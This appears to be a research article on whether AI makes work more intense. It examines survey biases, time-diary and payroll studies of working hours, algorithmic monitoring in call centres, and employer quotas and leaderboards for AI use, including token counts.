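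Survey questions can also produce a high figure that has little to do with AI. Jabra, which makes headsets and video-conferencing equipment, surveyed more than 6,000 knowledge workers. *AI broadens work rather than reducing it, study finds* (Tilo, 2026) reports that 85% were doing more of at least one type of work than a year earlier, which Jabra took as evidence that AI broadens work. But the question covered any change over the year, whatever the cause. Counting everyone who reported growth in at least one type of work also makes a high figure almost inevitable. If people answered by tossing a coin for each of the five types Tilo lists, 97% would report growth in at least one.

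### Work for colleagues

Some surveys have tried to measure the extra work that AI users make for their colleagues. In September 2025, researchers at the coaching company BetterUp and Stanford University's Social Media Lab gave the name "workslop" to AI-made work that looks finished but lacks the substance to move a task forward. In their survey of 1,150 full-time American desk workers, published in *Harvard Business Review*, 40% had received some in the previous month. They estimated that dealing with each incident took nearly two hours.

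On these figures, if people who receive workslop get it once a month, dealing with it takes an average of about 48 minutes a month across all workers. If they get it once a week, the average is more than three hours a month. The Census Bureau's figures suggest that AI users save about eight hours a month, so frequent workslop could cancel a substantial part of the gain.

The wording of the question probably raised the number of people who said yes. Respondents had to say whether they had received work that they *believed* AI had produced and that was unhelpful, of low quality or apparently careless. People can't always tell whether a chatbot or a colleague wrote a bad report, and respondents had no matching chance to mention AI-made work that had saved them time. BetterUp also sells coaching that might help with the problem.

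The Work AI Institute's *Work AI Index* (2026) reports that 28% of 6,000 digital workers surveyed in the United States, Britain and Australia blamed their own mistakes on AI. The research draws on data from Glean, which sells AI software for workplaces. If workers tell colleagues that AI made these mistakes, those colleagues will overestimate how much of their correcting is due to AI.

Later polls nevertheless suggest that correcting colleagues' AI output is common. In the Hubstaff poll, 53% of AI users said they received work that needed substantial correction at least once a month, and 45% spent an hour or more each week reviewing or fixing it. Some of that would replace time people used to spend correcting work written without AI, which the poll didn't measure. People seem to put less effort into correcting output they requested themselves. In a survey by Epoch AI, they kept about two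 thirds of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and heavily reworked or mostly redid only 5%. The amount of editing had no consistent relation to the time they said they saved.

Like other checking, making corrections intensifies a job only if people have to fit it around their existing work. That seems likely, because a recipient rarely knows in advance that a report will need two more hours of work.

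### Tiring hours and lighter workloads

Workers can save time with AI and still end the day mentally exhausted. In *Harvard Business Review* in March 2026, BCG researchers called an extreme form of this "AI brain fry", which they defined as mental fatigue from using or supervising AI tools beyond one's cognitive capacity. In their survey of 1,488 full-time American workers, 14% of AI users said they had experienced it. People whose AI tools needed a lot of supervision reported 14% more mental effort and 12% more fatigue than people whose tools needed little. But burnout was 15% lower among those who used AI to take over repetitive tasks. Similarly, in the medical trials, a tool that did the typing left clinicians less exhausted.

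In Business Phoenix's *Artificial Intelligence, Workload, and Productivity Expectations* reports a higher figure, based on a looser definition. In a poll of 1,250 American corporate workers by the job-search website ResumeTemplates.com, 37% reported "AI fatigue", which included feeling overwhelmed by having to learn AI as well as by using it. Learning may become easier with practice, while supervision could take up more of the day as agents do more work. Both definitions name AI as the cause, so someone who is tired because of a large project or a new baby has to judge how much of the tiredness comes from AI.

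Surveys that were not designed around a specific complaint find less strain. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that most of the frequent AI users in a Gallup survey noticed no change in mental effort, although they spent less time searching and writing. In a global survey by the payroll company ADP, AI users reported less stress than other workers. ADP Research notes that they did not report feeling more productive, so they may have used AI to make their work easier rather than to do more of it. Another possible explanation for the lower stress is that people with calmer jobs have more time to learn the tools.

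Software developers are the clearest example of how a job can become easier overall while some hours of it become harder. In August and September 2026, Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who used AI agents to write code and run commands (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). They asked the developers whether agents had reduced their workload and, separately, how mentally demanding they found ten activities involved in supervising an agent.

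| Answer | Share of developers |
|---|---|
| Agents reduced their workload | 83% |
| Agents reduced the mental effort that tasks require | 72% |
| Agents made coding more enjoyable | 72% |
| At least five of the ten supervision activities were very or extremely demanding | 63% |
| Both a lighter workload and at least five such activities | 50% |

Respondents most often rated three activities as very or extremely demanding: reviewing code they had not written (59%), tracking changes across files or agents (58%), and coping with uncertainty about whether the output was correct and complete (57%).

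These answers are compatible because workload depends on both the number of hours and the effort in each. Suppose a developer used to spend eight hours writing a program at normal effort, or 8 units of work. With an agent, the same job takes five hours of supervision at 1.3 times normal effort, or 6.5 units. If the other three hours stay free, her workload falls, although each hour she works is more tiring. If her employer fills them with more supervision, her workload rises to 10.4 units.

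Some developers reduce the strain by checking less. Half of those surveyed agreed that they sometimes approved code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long, and those who did so more readily also felt somewhat more pressure to keep up with others. Pressure may lead people to approve code too quickly, or people who approve quickly may raise the pace for everyone else. Developers who found monitoring agents alongside other work more demanding also tended to say that agents had reduced their job satisfaction. These are correlations within one survey of people who still use agents, so it excludes anyone who gave them up because supervising them was unbearable.

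### Who answers

Most surveys of AI users miss people who stopped using a tool because it disappointed them. Gallup's *AI and Workplace Productivity* reports that 45% of employees who used AI for one or two purposes said it had improved their productivity, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Wider use may bring larger benefits, but people who find AI helpful also have more reason to try it on other tasks.

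AI users also differ from their colleagues before they start using AI. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, notes that they are more likely to have good jobs already, which could make AI's effects on workers look better than they are. In Korea, by contrast, highly motivated people and those who worked long hours were more likely to use AI. Someone who worked ten hours more a week was 2.3 percentage points more likely to have used it for work, after the economists accounted for occupation, education and other differences. A survey comparing users with non-users would therefore have the same problem as ActivTrak's 90-minute gap.

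Some responses to online surveys may not come from people. Wu and colleagues received 583 submissions and kept 203. They excluded 251 for being suspiciously quick and 43 as duplicates. In five submissions, the respondent identified itself as a bot or language model. Many of the excluded submissions may have come from careless people who wanted the six-dollar payment, and some may have come from honest people who read fast. Still, a short commercial poll without such checks could contain many worthless answers.

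Official surveys of working conditions avoid several of these problems. They select people at random and ask about pace without mentioning AI, so people's opinions of AI should not affect who takes part or how they answer. One example is the British survey that found a fall in high-speed work between 2017 and 2024. The European Working Conditions Survey, which the EU agency Eurofound has run since the early 1990s, asks similar questions. Its latest round, in 2024, covered more than 36,000 workers in 35 countries.

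Both surveys came too early to show much about workplaces in which AI agents are common. Kemp's *Rising AI Adoption Spurs Workforce Changes*, which draws on a Gallup survey of 23,717 people, reports that even in February 2026 only 13% of American employees used AI every day and 28% used it at least a few times a week. If AI had raised the share of daily users working at very high speed by ten percentage points, the national figure would have risen by only 1.3 points, which a survey could easily miss. Researchers could test the effect better by asking the same people about their pace several times and using difference-in-differences. For hours and pay, they can also check the answers against official records, as economists in Denmark have done.

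## Time diaries and payroll records

Two large studies of working hours seem to contradict each other. In American time diaries, people in jobs exposed to AI work longer weeks, by as much as 3.75 hours after the release of ChatGPT. In Danish payroll records, people who use chatbots work the same hours and earn the same as they would have without them. Neither study measures how hard people work per hour, so neither shows whether AI makes work more intense.

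### How the diary study measures AI exposure

For its *American Time Use Survey*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks thousands of Americans a year to list everything they did the day before. A diary can include unpaid time spent on a job at home, as long as the person describes it as work. Jiang and colleagues used the diaries of 124,385 people from 2004 to 2023. They left out the technology sector because they wanted to study people who use AI rather than build it. The average was 35.2 hours of work a week, which seems low because it includes part-timers, holidays and some people without a job.

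The weekly hours are each person's diary day multiplied by seven, so a nine-hour Tuesday becomes a 63-hour week and a free Sunday becomes a week without work. These errors cancel out over many diaries, but detecting a change of an hour or two takes a lot of diaries.

The diaries don't record whether anyone used AI, so Jiang and colleagues estimated each occupation's exposure from patents. They took about 9,000 of the most cited AI patents granted since 2000, and lists of tasks for about 950 occupations from a US Department of Labor database. An OpenAI language model then scored how closely each patent matched each occupation's tasks, from 1 to 10. For example, a patent for recommending products based on what shoppers had viewed scored 7 for retail salespeople. An occupation's exposure in a given year is the sum of its scores for patents from the latest five years:

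$$E_{o,t} = \sum_{i \in \Theta_t} s_{o,i}$$

Here $s_{o,i}$ is the score of patent $i$ for occupation $o$, and $\Theta_t$ is the set of patents from the five years ending in year $t$. Finally, they ranked the occupations from 1 to 100 within each year. Management analysts rank near the top, and barbers and dancers near the bottom.

A high rank means that inventors have patented AI related to a job's tasks, whether or not any employer bought it. Much of this AI, such as software that completes words as people type, is older than chatbots. Because ranks are relative, the average rank can't rise, even though average exposure quadrupled over the period. The study can therefore show only whether hours grew more in exposed jobs than in others.

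For the period around ChatGPT's release, Jiang and colleagues compared diaries from 2022 and 2023. They used a different measure, developed by Andrea Eisfeldt and others, which estimates how many of an occupation's tasks ChatGPT could help with.

### Longer weeks in exposed jobs

The main results compare an occupation at the 25th percentile of exposure with one at the 75th. The margins of error below follow from the study's published statistics.

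| Comparison | Diaries | Extra hours a week | Margin of error (95%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from 2022 to 2023, by exposure to ChatGPT | 8,148 | 3.75 | 0.9 to 6.6 |
| 2004–2023, between occupations, by patent exposure | 124,059 | 2.25 | 1.0 to 3.5 |
| 2004–2023, within occupations, by patent exposure | 124,059 | 1.15 | 0.3 to 2.0 |

The 2.25-hour figure could partly reflect the kinds of jobs that rank high. Managers may have worked long hours before there were AI patents related to their work, and adjusting for age, education and industry doesn't fully correct for this. The 1.15-hour figure is more informative because it measures how hours in an occupation changed as that occupation moved up the ranking. But it describes a rise of 50 places, which few occupations are likely to have made. A rise of ten places would correspond to about 14 more minutes of work a week.

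Layoffs don't seem to explain the longer weeks. Jiang and colleagues found almost no relation between exposure and employment, so people in exposed jobs were probably not taking over the work of laid-off coworkers.

Most of the extra work replaced time away from screens. Within occupations, a 50-place climb was associated with about 0.9 fewer hours a week of activities such as relaxing, travelling for pleasure, eating and sleeping. Time spent watching television, gaming and using a computer for fun barely changed. If this pattern is right, people lost some of the rest that helps them recover from work. However, the same climb was associated with a fall of only 0.026 points in job satisfaction, measured on a five-point scale on the job-review website Glassdoor.

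### Monitoring and bargaining power

Jiang and colleagues used the sudden move to remote work in 2020 to test whether monitoring lengthens the working day. They had a language model rate 65 occupations that people can do from home on how much AI could help employers direct, evaluate and discipline workers. From 2020 on, employees in jobs at the 75th percentile of this rating worked 2.2 more hours a week than before, relative to those at the 25th. The self-employed, who have no boss to monitor them, showed no such change.

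This fits the contract model's prediction, but only a tenth of respondents are self-employed, so the estimate for them must be less precise. The rating also measures what monitoring software could do, not whether employers installed it. Across all occupations, travel agents and bookkeeping clerks rate high, while clergy and artists rate low. The pandemic disrupted these jobs in very different ways, regardless of what software their employers bought. The study adjusts for yearly changes in each industry, which partly solves this problem.

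To test the role of bargaining power, Jiang and colleagues looked at whether hours rose less where workers had more choice of employer, or where firms had more power over prices and so more profit to share. They used a version of the patent measure that subtracts patents likely to replace workers in a job from those likely to help them. Within an occupation, a 50-place climb on that measure went with about 2.3% higher hourly pay. The table shows the extra weekly hours that went with the same climb under different conditions.

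| Condition | Where it doesn't hold | Where it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Many employers compete for the occupation | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Vacancies are high relative to employment | 2.1 | −0.9 |
| The firm's products differ from its rivals' | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| A few firms dominate the product market | 1.4 | −0.2 |

The second and fourth differences are statistically strong, the first is weak, and the third could be due to chance. The vacancy result is the most striking because the extra hours disappear where employers struggle to fill jobs. We would expect this if workers who could easily leave could refuse a longer week. But staff shortages can also push hours up, so this test may understate how much bargaining power protects workers.

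### Danish payroll records

In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) could tell which workers used AI. They and Statistics Denmark surveyed workers in 11 occupations where chatbots should matter most, including software developers, office clerks, teachers and journalists. About 25,000 people at 7,000 workplaces answered in late 2024. They then linked the answers to monthly records of each person's earnings, hours and occupation up to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

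Only 22% of the people invited completed the survey, so the researchers tested whether keen AI users were more likely to reply. They had randomly offered people a chance to win prizes of 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes attracted more replies, but the extra respondents reported almost the same use of AI as the others, which makes a serious bias less likely.

Humlum and Vestergaard used difference-in-differences to compare changes since November 2022 and found that chatbot use had an effect close to zero on earnings and recorded hours. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Users whose employers encouraged AI did earn about 9% more than similar people in the same occupation who neither used it nor had such encouragement, and users without encouragement earned about 4% more, but users had also earned more before ChatGPT existed. A study that compared only users and non-users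 in 2024 would have wrongly credited chatbots with the higher earnings, the same kind of mistake as blaming AI for users' longer days because of ActivTrak's 90-minute gap.

Earnings also stayed flat among daily users and among people who said AI saved them over an hour on each day they used it. Workplaces that encouraged chatbots did not hire or cut staff any faster than others. Among users, 97.7% said that AI had not affected their earnings. The method could detect change, since it found that chatbot users had become more likely to move to a new occupation.

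### Busier with other things

Pay and hours stayed the same, but many people's tasks changed. Among users who saved time, 85% said they spent some of it on other tasks and 29% on more of the same task. Only 7% took more breaks and 6% more leisure. People could give several answers, so these figures don't show how much of the saved time went to each use. The economists estimate that users saved about 3% of their working time on average, or a little over an hour in a 40-hour week.

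The Danish answers suggest much less on-the-job leisure than economists inferred from the Korean survey. But the Danish survey asked people directly what they did with the time they saved, and some may have been reluctant to tell a government agency that they took longer breaks.

About 8% of users at workplaces with no AI initiative had taken on new tasks because of chatbots, compared with roughly 17% where the employer encouraged AI, supplied a chatbot or offered training. Humlum and Vestergaard classified about 35% of the new AI-related tasks as checking AI output or making sure people used it properly. Others involved drafting text with AI or fitting the tools into existing routines. One legal professional was writing their organisation's rules on AI.

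AI can also create work for people who don't use it in their jobs. About one in ten teachers who had not used AI for work reported a heavier workload because of it, mostly from monitoring and dealing with pupils' use of chatbots. A comparison of users with non-users would miss this kind of work, or even make AI look better, because the extra work falls on the non-users.

These jobs became broader, but not necessarily more intense. If an office clerk saves an hour on letters and spends it checking a colleague's AI-written report, the payroll records look the same whether the checking is easy or exhausting. The survey also had no questions about pace or tiredness.

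### Why the two studies disagree

Jiang and colleagues compared occupations in the United States, while Humlum and Vestergaard mainly compared people within the same occupation in Denmark. If managers responded to ChatGPT by asking every marketing specialist for more work, including those who never use it, the American study could detect the longer hours but the main Danish comparison would miss them.

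Humlum and Vestergaard checked for this by comparing their 11 occupations with the rest of the economy. The 11 accounted for 20% of all recorded hours in Denmark both before and after ChatGPT's release. If hours in these jobs had risen by a tenth while hours elsewhere stayed the same, the share would have reached nearly 22%. They also cite Finnish research by Antti Kauhanen and Petri Rouvinen, which found no unusual change in hours or earnings in exposed occupations. The choice of comparison group is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the disagreement.

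Unpaid work could explain more of the difference between the American and Danish results. Danish employers report hours to the authorities, and for someone on a fixed salary these are usually the hours in the contract. A developer with a 37-hour contract who works 41 hours would then be recorded as working 37. An American time diary would include the extra four hours if she reported them. The Danish results are therefore strong evidence that chatbots did not lengthen paid hours, but they provide little evidence about unpaid work.

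Yet the American study also found longer hours among people paid by the hour. For them, a rise of 50 places in the exposure ranking was associated with about 1.7 more hours of work a week, at least as large an increase as among workers in general. Employers normally have to pay hourly workers for extra time, so much of this increase should appear in American payroll records. Nobody has yet linked diaries to payroll records to check.

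Danish workers also have more protection than American ones. Collective agreements cover 81% of employees in Denmark, far more than in the United States, and EU law limits the average working week to 48 hours. The United States has no general limit for adults, and many salaried employees there get no overtime pay. If bargaining power protects people from longer weeks, as the American results suggest, AI could lengthen hours in the United States but not in Denmark. But centralised pay bargaining can't explain why Danish earnings stayed flat. Chatbots had no detectable effect on earnings among teachers, most of whom have centrally negotiated pay, or among software developers, who negotiate their own.

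The effects of AI are harder to separate from those of the pandemic in the American data. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI can also be done at home. On a typical working day in 2025, 35% of employed Americans worked at least partly at home, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *American Time Use Survey* (2026). Allwork.Space's *More Americans Worked From Home In 2025, Despite Return-To-Office Push* (2026) reports that the share among full-time workers is still more than ten percentage points above its pre-pandemic level. People at home may start earlier, finish later or spend their former commute working. If they changed these habits between 2022 and 2023, or employers called them back to the office, hours in exposed jobs could have shifted for reasons unrelated to ChatGPT. The Danish study is less vulnerable to this problem because it compares people in the same occupation and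 follows each of them from before ChatGPT's release.

### Could the week have grown by a tenth in a year?

An extra 3.75 hours is 10.7% of the average working time in the diaries, a large change in such a short time. By comparison, the full-time American week shrank by about five hours between 1929 and 2000.

It looks even larger when we consider how few people were using AI. In late 2024, only about 35% of workers in Denmark's 11 highly exposed occupations used a chatbot for work at least once a week. Suppose American use in 2023 was as high in exposed jobs and zero in the others, which is generous. If only users worked longer, each would have had to add

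$$\frac{3.75}{0.35} \approx 10.7$$

hours a week, or more than two hours every working day. Most American workers still did not use AI regularly in the summer of 2026, as Lazer and colleagues found. AI could have lengthened non-users' hours as well, by making them fear for their jobs or leading managers to expect more. But Jiang and colleagues found no increase in Glassdoor complaints about job security in exposed occupations, although those reviews end in June 2023.

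Some of the more detailed results are even harder to believe. In the quarter of diaries from jobs that generative AI should complement most, a 50-place difference in exposure goes with 8.9 more hours a week, a quarter of average working time. Chance probably explains much of an estimate this large. The margin of error for the main result extends down to 0.9 hours, which is much more plausible, but something else that changed in 2023 might have caused even a difference that small. With only one year of data before ChatGPT and one after, this test can't show whether hours in exposed jobs were already rising.

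Official figures on paid hours don't show a jump either. In the government's monthly survey of employers, the average private-sector week stayed between 34 and 35 hours throughout 2022 and 2023. Hours could still have risen in exposed jobs while falling elsewhere, and the survey doesn't count unpaid work. But a 10% rise across half the workforce would probably have raised the average noticeably unless most of the extra time was unpaid.

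### Hours in 2024 and 2025

The American diaries now cover two more years, during which AI use became much more common. The figures below come from the Bureau of Labor Statistics.

| Average | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked per day by employed people, including days off | 4.95 | 5.02 |
| Hours worked on days when they worked | 7.60 | 7.66 |
| Share of employed people who worked on an average day | 65.0% | 65.5% |
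| Hours of leisure and sports per day, everyone aged 15 and over | 5.07 | 5.16 |

Employed people worked about half an hour more a week in 2025 than in 2024. Roughly half of the increase came from working on more days, and the rest from working nearly four minutes longer per day worked. Leisure time also rose, by about five minutes a day, but that average includes retired people and others without jobs. The change in working time is small enough to be due to chance, and the bureau has posted a notice about how the 2025 government shutdown affected the survey.

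Working time averaged 34.7 hours a week in 2024 and 35.1 in 2025, also close to the 35.2-hour average that Jiang and colleagues calculated for 2004 to 2023. The official figures include technology workers and people over 65, whom Jiang and colleagues left out. Still, these figures give no sign that Americans as a whole now work much longer than they did before generative AI.

National averages can hide a shift between occupations, but researchers could look for one by repeating the comparison of exposed and less exposed jobs with the 2024 and 2025 data from the same diaries. If ChatGPT caused the jump in 2023, the gap should have widened as more people started using AI. If the jump came from chance or from changes after the pandemic, much of it should have disappeared.

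## Monitoring, output targets and quotas for AI use

Time diaries and payroll records don't measure how hard people work, but many employers have software meant to do so by scoring calls, messages, screens and code. This is part of algorithmic management, in which software assigns, times, monitors or rates work in place of a supervisor. Some employers have also begun to track how much each employee uses AI. An employer that scores a support agent's calls puts pressure on her to handle them faster or better, and if it also counts her chatbot queries, she is pushed to use the chatbot whether or not it helps with the calls.

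### From a recording to a target

Call centres recorded calls long before generative AI, but a supervisor had to listen to them and might check five of the 600 that an agent took in a month. Software can now transcribe all 600, and a language model can complete a checklist for each one, such as whether the agent solved the problem and followed the refund rules. The software adds up the answers, combines them with call length and the gap before the next call, and ranks the team. The same method works for emails and code. Other monitoring programs take regular screenshots or log which applications are open and how often someone types.

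A score affects the work only when the employer uses it. A supervisor might use low scores to choose which calls to discuss with an agent. Some employers attach bonuses or warnings to the scores, or let software cancel the shifts of people who score badly.

Setting targets by comparing workers can raise the pace of work even if no manager decides to raise it. Suppose software sets each month's target at the speed that the fastest quarter of the team reached the month before. Everyone else speeds up to meet it, the fastest quarter gets faster too, and the target rises again. Holding back can protect a worker from the usual ratchet effect, in which her own output raises her target. Here her colleagues' output raises it, so holding back helps only if the whole team does it.

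Scoring every call can also be fairer than scoring a sample. Suppose an agent's scores vary from call to call with a standard deviation of 15 points out of 100. The average of five calls then has a standard error of 15/√5, or 6.7 points, so two equally good agents could easily end up ten points apart. With 600 calls, the standard error is 0.6 points. In the contract model, this reduction in noise makes it worthwhile to tie pay more closely to results.

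Scoring more calls doesn't remove errors that always go the same way. *Racial Disparities in Automated Speech Recognition* (Koenecke et al., 2020) found that speech recognition from five large technology companies got 35% of words wrong for Black American speakers and 19% for white ones. The technology has improved since then, but an agent whose accent causes transcription errors could still lose points on every call, and averaging 600 calls would make the wrong score look precise.

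### How common algorithmic management is

The OECD's *How widespread is algorithmic management in workplaces?* provides the widest comparison between countries. It reports a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about 15 kinds of tool, from software that allocates shifts to software that sanctions poor performance. The last row of the table comes from TUAC's *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025), a summary of the same survey by the body that represents trade unions at the OECD.

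| Firms with at least one tool to | United States | France, Germany, Italy and Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, monitor or evaluate workers | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| Instruct workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| Monitor workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| Evaluate workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| Monitor conversations and messages | 55% | 6% | 8% |

The OECD's *AI and work* reports that more than three quarters of the American managers said their firm had at least ten of the 15 algorithmic management tools, while European firms most often had three to five. These figures make algorithmic management look more intrusive than it usually is. A program that draws up the weekly rota counts as a tool, many of the tools contain no AI, and a firm counts as a user even if the software covers only a few of its staff.

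Surveys of workers give lower figures. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre surveyed people in every EU country in 2024 and 2025. Its *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software records the working hours of 37% of workers, allocates working time for 24% and allocates tasks for 21%. Employers monitor the internet use of about 14%. Only 2% experience all four main types the report distinguishes: location monitoring, monitoring of computer activity, direction by software and evaluation by software.

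Social Europe's *The Algorithmic Workplace* reports that 12% of respondents in the same survey said their employer monitored their calls or emails. That is twice the share of European firms in the OECD survey that monitor conversations. The questions differ, though, and an employer can log who calls whom without analysing what is said. The most intrusive monitoring is also most common in some central and eastern European countries, which the OECD did not survey.

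Gonzalez Vazquez, Fernandez Macias and colleagues (2025) used the EU survey and found no significant link between some forms of monitoring and working conditions. Conditions were generally worse for people under the full combination of these forms, and for people under the forms most common in manual work. Employers may monitor these jobs more closely because they were already hard or badly paid, so the software may not be the cause. Online platform workers, who find jobs through apps and websites, face much closer supervision. In Eurofound's *Algorithmic control*, three quarters of them reported constant time tracking and half reported surveillance of their screens.

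In the OECD survey, 60% of managers who used these tools said the tools improved their decisions, mainly by giving them more information sooner. American managers commonly thought the tools reduced bias, but European and Japanese managers were more likely to see no change or more bias. Nearly two thirds of all users had at least one concern, and 27% said the tools did not adequately protect workers' physical and mental health.

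### Scores, pace and stress in call centres

Most research on call centres suggests that the effect of monitoring depends on how intense it is and what the employer uses it for. Holman, Chissick and Totterdell surveyed 347 agents at two British call centres for *The Effects of Performance Monitoring on Emotional Labor and Well-Being in Call Centers* (2002). Agents had worse well-being if they felt the monitoring was intense, and better well-being if they got quick feedback against clear criteria and thought the purpose was to help them improve.

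Sprigg and Jackson's *Call Centers as Lean Service Environments* (2006), a survey of 823 call handlers at 36 centres, also linked monitoring to strain, and found a similar link for scripts that dictated what handlers said. Job design, including workload and how much control handlers had, explained much of the link. Both studies relied on workers' own reports at one point in time, and stressed people may notice monitoring more.

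*A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes* (Ravid and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples with more than 23,000 people from many kinds of work. On average, monitoring was associated with no improvement in performance and slightly more stress (a correlation of 0.11). The average for performance could hide gains in some jobs and losses in others.

*The Janus Face of Artificial Intelligence Feedback* (Tong et al., 2021) describes a field experiment at a financial technology company. Call-centre employees who got AI-generated feedback performed about 13% better than those who got feedback from managers. Telling employees that the feedback came from AI lowered their performance by about 5%. The experiment measured results rather than effort or stress, so employees may have improved because they became more skilled or because they worked harder. It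 also took place before language models could assess a whole conversation in detail.

In call centres, monitoring also lets employers respond quickly when a tool saves time. Agents can't hide the time saved, as office workers sometimes can. Suppose an agent takes ten five-minute calls an hour, which leaves her a total of ten minutes between calls. An AI assistant cuts each call to four minutes, so she now has 20 minutes between calls. The scheduling software records the shorter calls and puts a fifth fewer agents on the next rota. Each agent then takes 12.5 calls an hour and again has ten minutes between calls, but she deals with a quarter more customers.

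### Mandates and leaderboards

Employers that track AI use do so because many employees ignore the tools the company has paid for. In a 2025 memo, Tobias Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, called AI use "a baseline expectation". He also wrote that performance reviews would include questions about it, and that teams wanting more staff first had to show why AI couldn't do the work. By September 2026, Lütke was complaining about workers whose AI-generated emails and code made extra work for colleagues (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*).

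Technology companies often measure AI use in tokens, the pieces of text, typically words or parts of words, that a language model reads or writes. AI companies charge by the token. At Meta, an employee built a leaderboard called "Claudeonomics" that ranked colleagues by token use. Fortune (2026) reports that the total exceeded 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million for each of the company's roughly 85,000 workers. The leaderboard came down after press coverage. Tom's Hardware's *Big tech has a tokenmaxxing habit* reports that Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, has said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer on $500,000 a year used less than $250,000 worth of tokens.

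Such comparisons encourage "tokenmaxxing", which means using AI to raise one's token count. Osmonbekov describes reports that Amazon employees ran AI agents on meaningless tasks to climb an unofficial leaderboard, KiroRank. Amazon had said token counts would not affect performance reviews, but some employees told the Financial Times they thought managers were watching the counts. The company closed KiroRank in May 2026 and replaced it with a measure of AI-assisted code that reaches users, according to the Miami Herald.

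Pressure to use a tool can add work. Bansal interviewed Amazon corporate employees for *Amazon is determined to use AI for everything* (2026), including a developer whose job had become fixing flawed code from the company's own AI tool. She described it as "trying to AI my way out of a problem that AI caused". A developer who was free not to use the tool could have written the code herself.

Amazon has since softened its position. In a memo to its software engineers, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token counts and similar metrics "deeply flawed" because they have little to do with what matters. Engineers may now report that AI doesn't help with their work. But Terkowitz also writes that these metrics correlate well with results, and encourages managers to look at the people who use AI most and least on their teams, so engineers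 who use it least may still have to explain why.

The cybersecurity company Mimecast has made AI use part of performance reviews without setting a quota. According to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026), employees who don't embrace the technology are likely to get lower ratings, and managers receive regular reports on each person's AI use. Part of the bonus depends on company targets that an executive, Tim Seamans, calls "almost unachievable" without rethinking work around AI. Seamans says that introducing the tools alone improves results by 10% to 15%. If the targets rise by more than that, employees have to make up the difference by organising their work better or working harder.

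Counts of AI use may also affect who keeps a job. Twenty-six Meta employees sued the company in July 2026, claiming that it used keystroke data, token dashboards and algorithmic rankings to select people for layoffs. They argue that people on medical or parental leave cannot build up such scores (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue*). An employee on leave for three months out of six would use half as many tokens as a colleague with the same weekly habits. Meta says the claims have no merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions.

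### A quota of 200 queries a month

The best evidence on AI quotas comes from a Chinese medical-device company that recorded the text of every query. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studies this company, which gave about 5,000 office, sales and research staff an AI assistant in March 2025. Only 14.8% tried it in the first month. The company then ordered everyone to submit at least 200 queries a month. Those who missed the target got a warning the first time and a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay, after that.

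Many more people tried the assistant, but only about 55% of staff had ever used it by the end of May. Few users went far beyond the target of 200 queries. Of employees who submitted any, 12% submitted exactly 200 and 95% no more than 220. Queries surged towards the end of the month, and 31% of them were repeats or had nothing to do with work. Employees complained that the quota took too much time. At two minutes a query, meeting it would take almost seven hours a month.

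In July the company halved the quota, but its branches made the change at different times, and some kept the old target for the rest of the year. This allowed Gong and colleagues to compare branches using difference-in-differences. The lower quota cut queries by 29 per employee per month, or 30% of the average. Repeated and off-task queries made up about 90% of that fall, and useful queries hardly changed, so most of the extra queries under the higher quota served only to meet it.

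Monthly sales also rose by 7% among sales staff in branches with the lower quota. The time saved can't easily explain this on its own, since dropping 29 two-minute queries saves about an hour a month, well under 1% of a full-time job, and dropping 100 saves only about 2%. The old quota may also have hurt sales through its timing, because staff rushed to meet it at the end of the month, when salespeople may also be trying to close deals. The sales figures cover just over 500 people, so the true effect could be smaller. Sales in the branches had followed similar trends before the change, which makes it less likely that the rise appeared because better-run branches switched first.

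### What an engineer's token spending measures

Few companies can read what their employees ask AI to do, so most see only how many tokens they use. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, a November 2026 case study, examined whether token use is related to an engineer's output. It covers 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes software for programmers, over five weeks in June, July and August 2026. The company's systems recorded the tokens in every exchange with a coding agent, and the researchers matched each engineer's weekly total to their number of code commits that week. JetBrains had set no target for AI use.

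Tokens are a poor measure of work partly because agents process the same text repeatedly. An agent usually resends the earlier conversation to the model with each new instruction. If every turn adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 1,000 on the first turn, 2,000 on the second and so on. Ten turns use 55,000 tokens and 20 turns use 210,000, so doubling the number of turns almost quadruples the number of tokens. In the typical exchange at JetBrains, the model received about 400 times as many tokens as it produced.

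To avoid comparing engineers in different jobs, the researchers compared each engineer's weeks with one another, using this model:

$$E[\text{tokens}_{it}] = \exp\left(c_i + d\,\log(\text{commits}_{it}) + t_t\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is engineer $i$'s usual level of token spending, and $t_t$ captures anything that affected everyone in week $t$, such as the release of a new AI model. If spending rose in proportion to output, $d$ would be 1. The estimate was 0.26, so an engineer who made twice their usual number of commits in a week used only about 20% more tokens ($2^{0.26} \approx 1.20$). Commits are a rough measure of output, and adjusting for this raised $d$ to 0.48, still far from 1.

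In weeks when engineers used twice as many tokens as usual, they made about 10% more commits. Even if the extra tokens caused the extra commits, a target that doubled token spending would raise output by only about 10%. Engineers who used twice as many tokens as other engineers made 8% more commits, which is hard to reconcile with Amazon's view that metrics like token use correlate well with results. Commits, lines of code and the researchers' other measures of work explained 38% of the differences in token spending between engineers and 13% of the changes from week to week. Up to about two fifths of the tokens had no relation to how many commits an engineer made that week.

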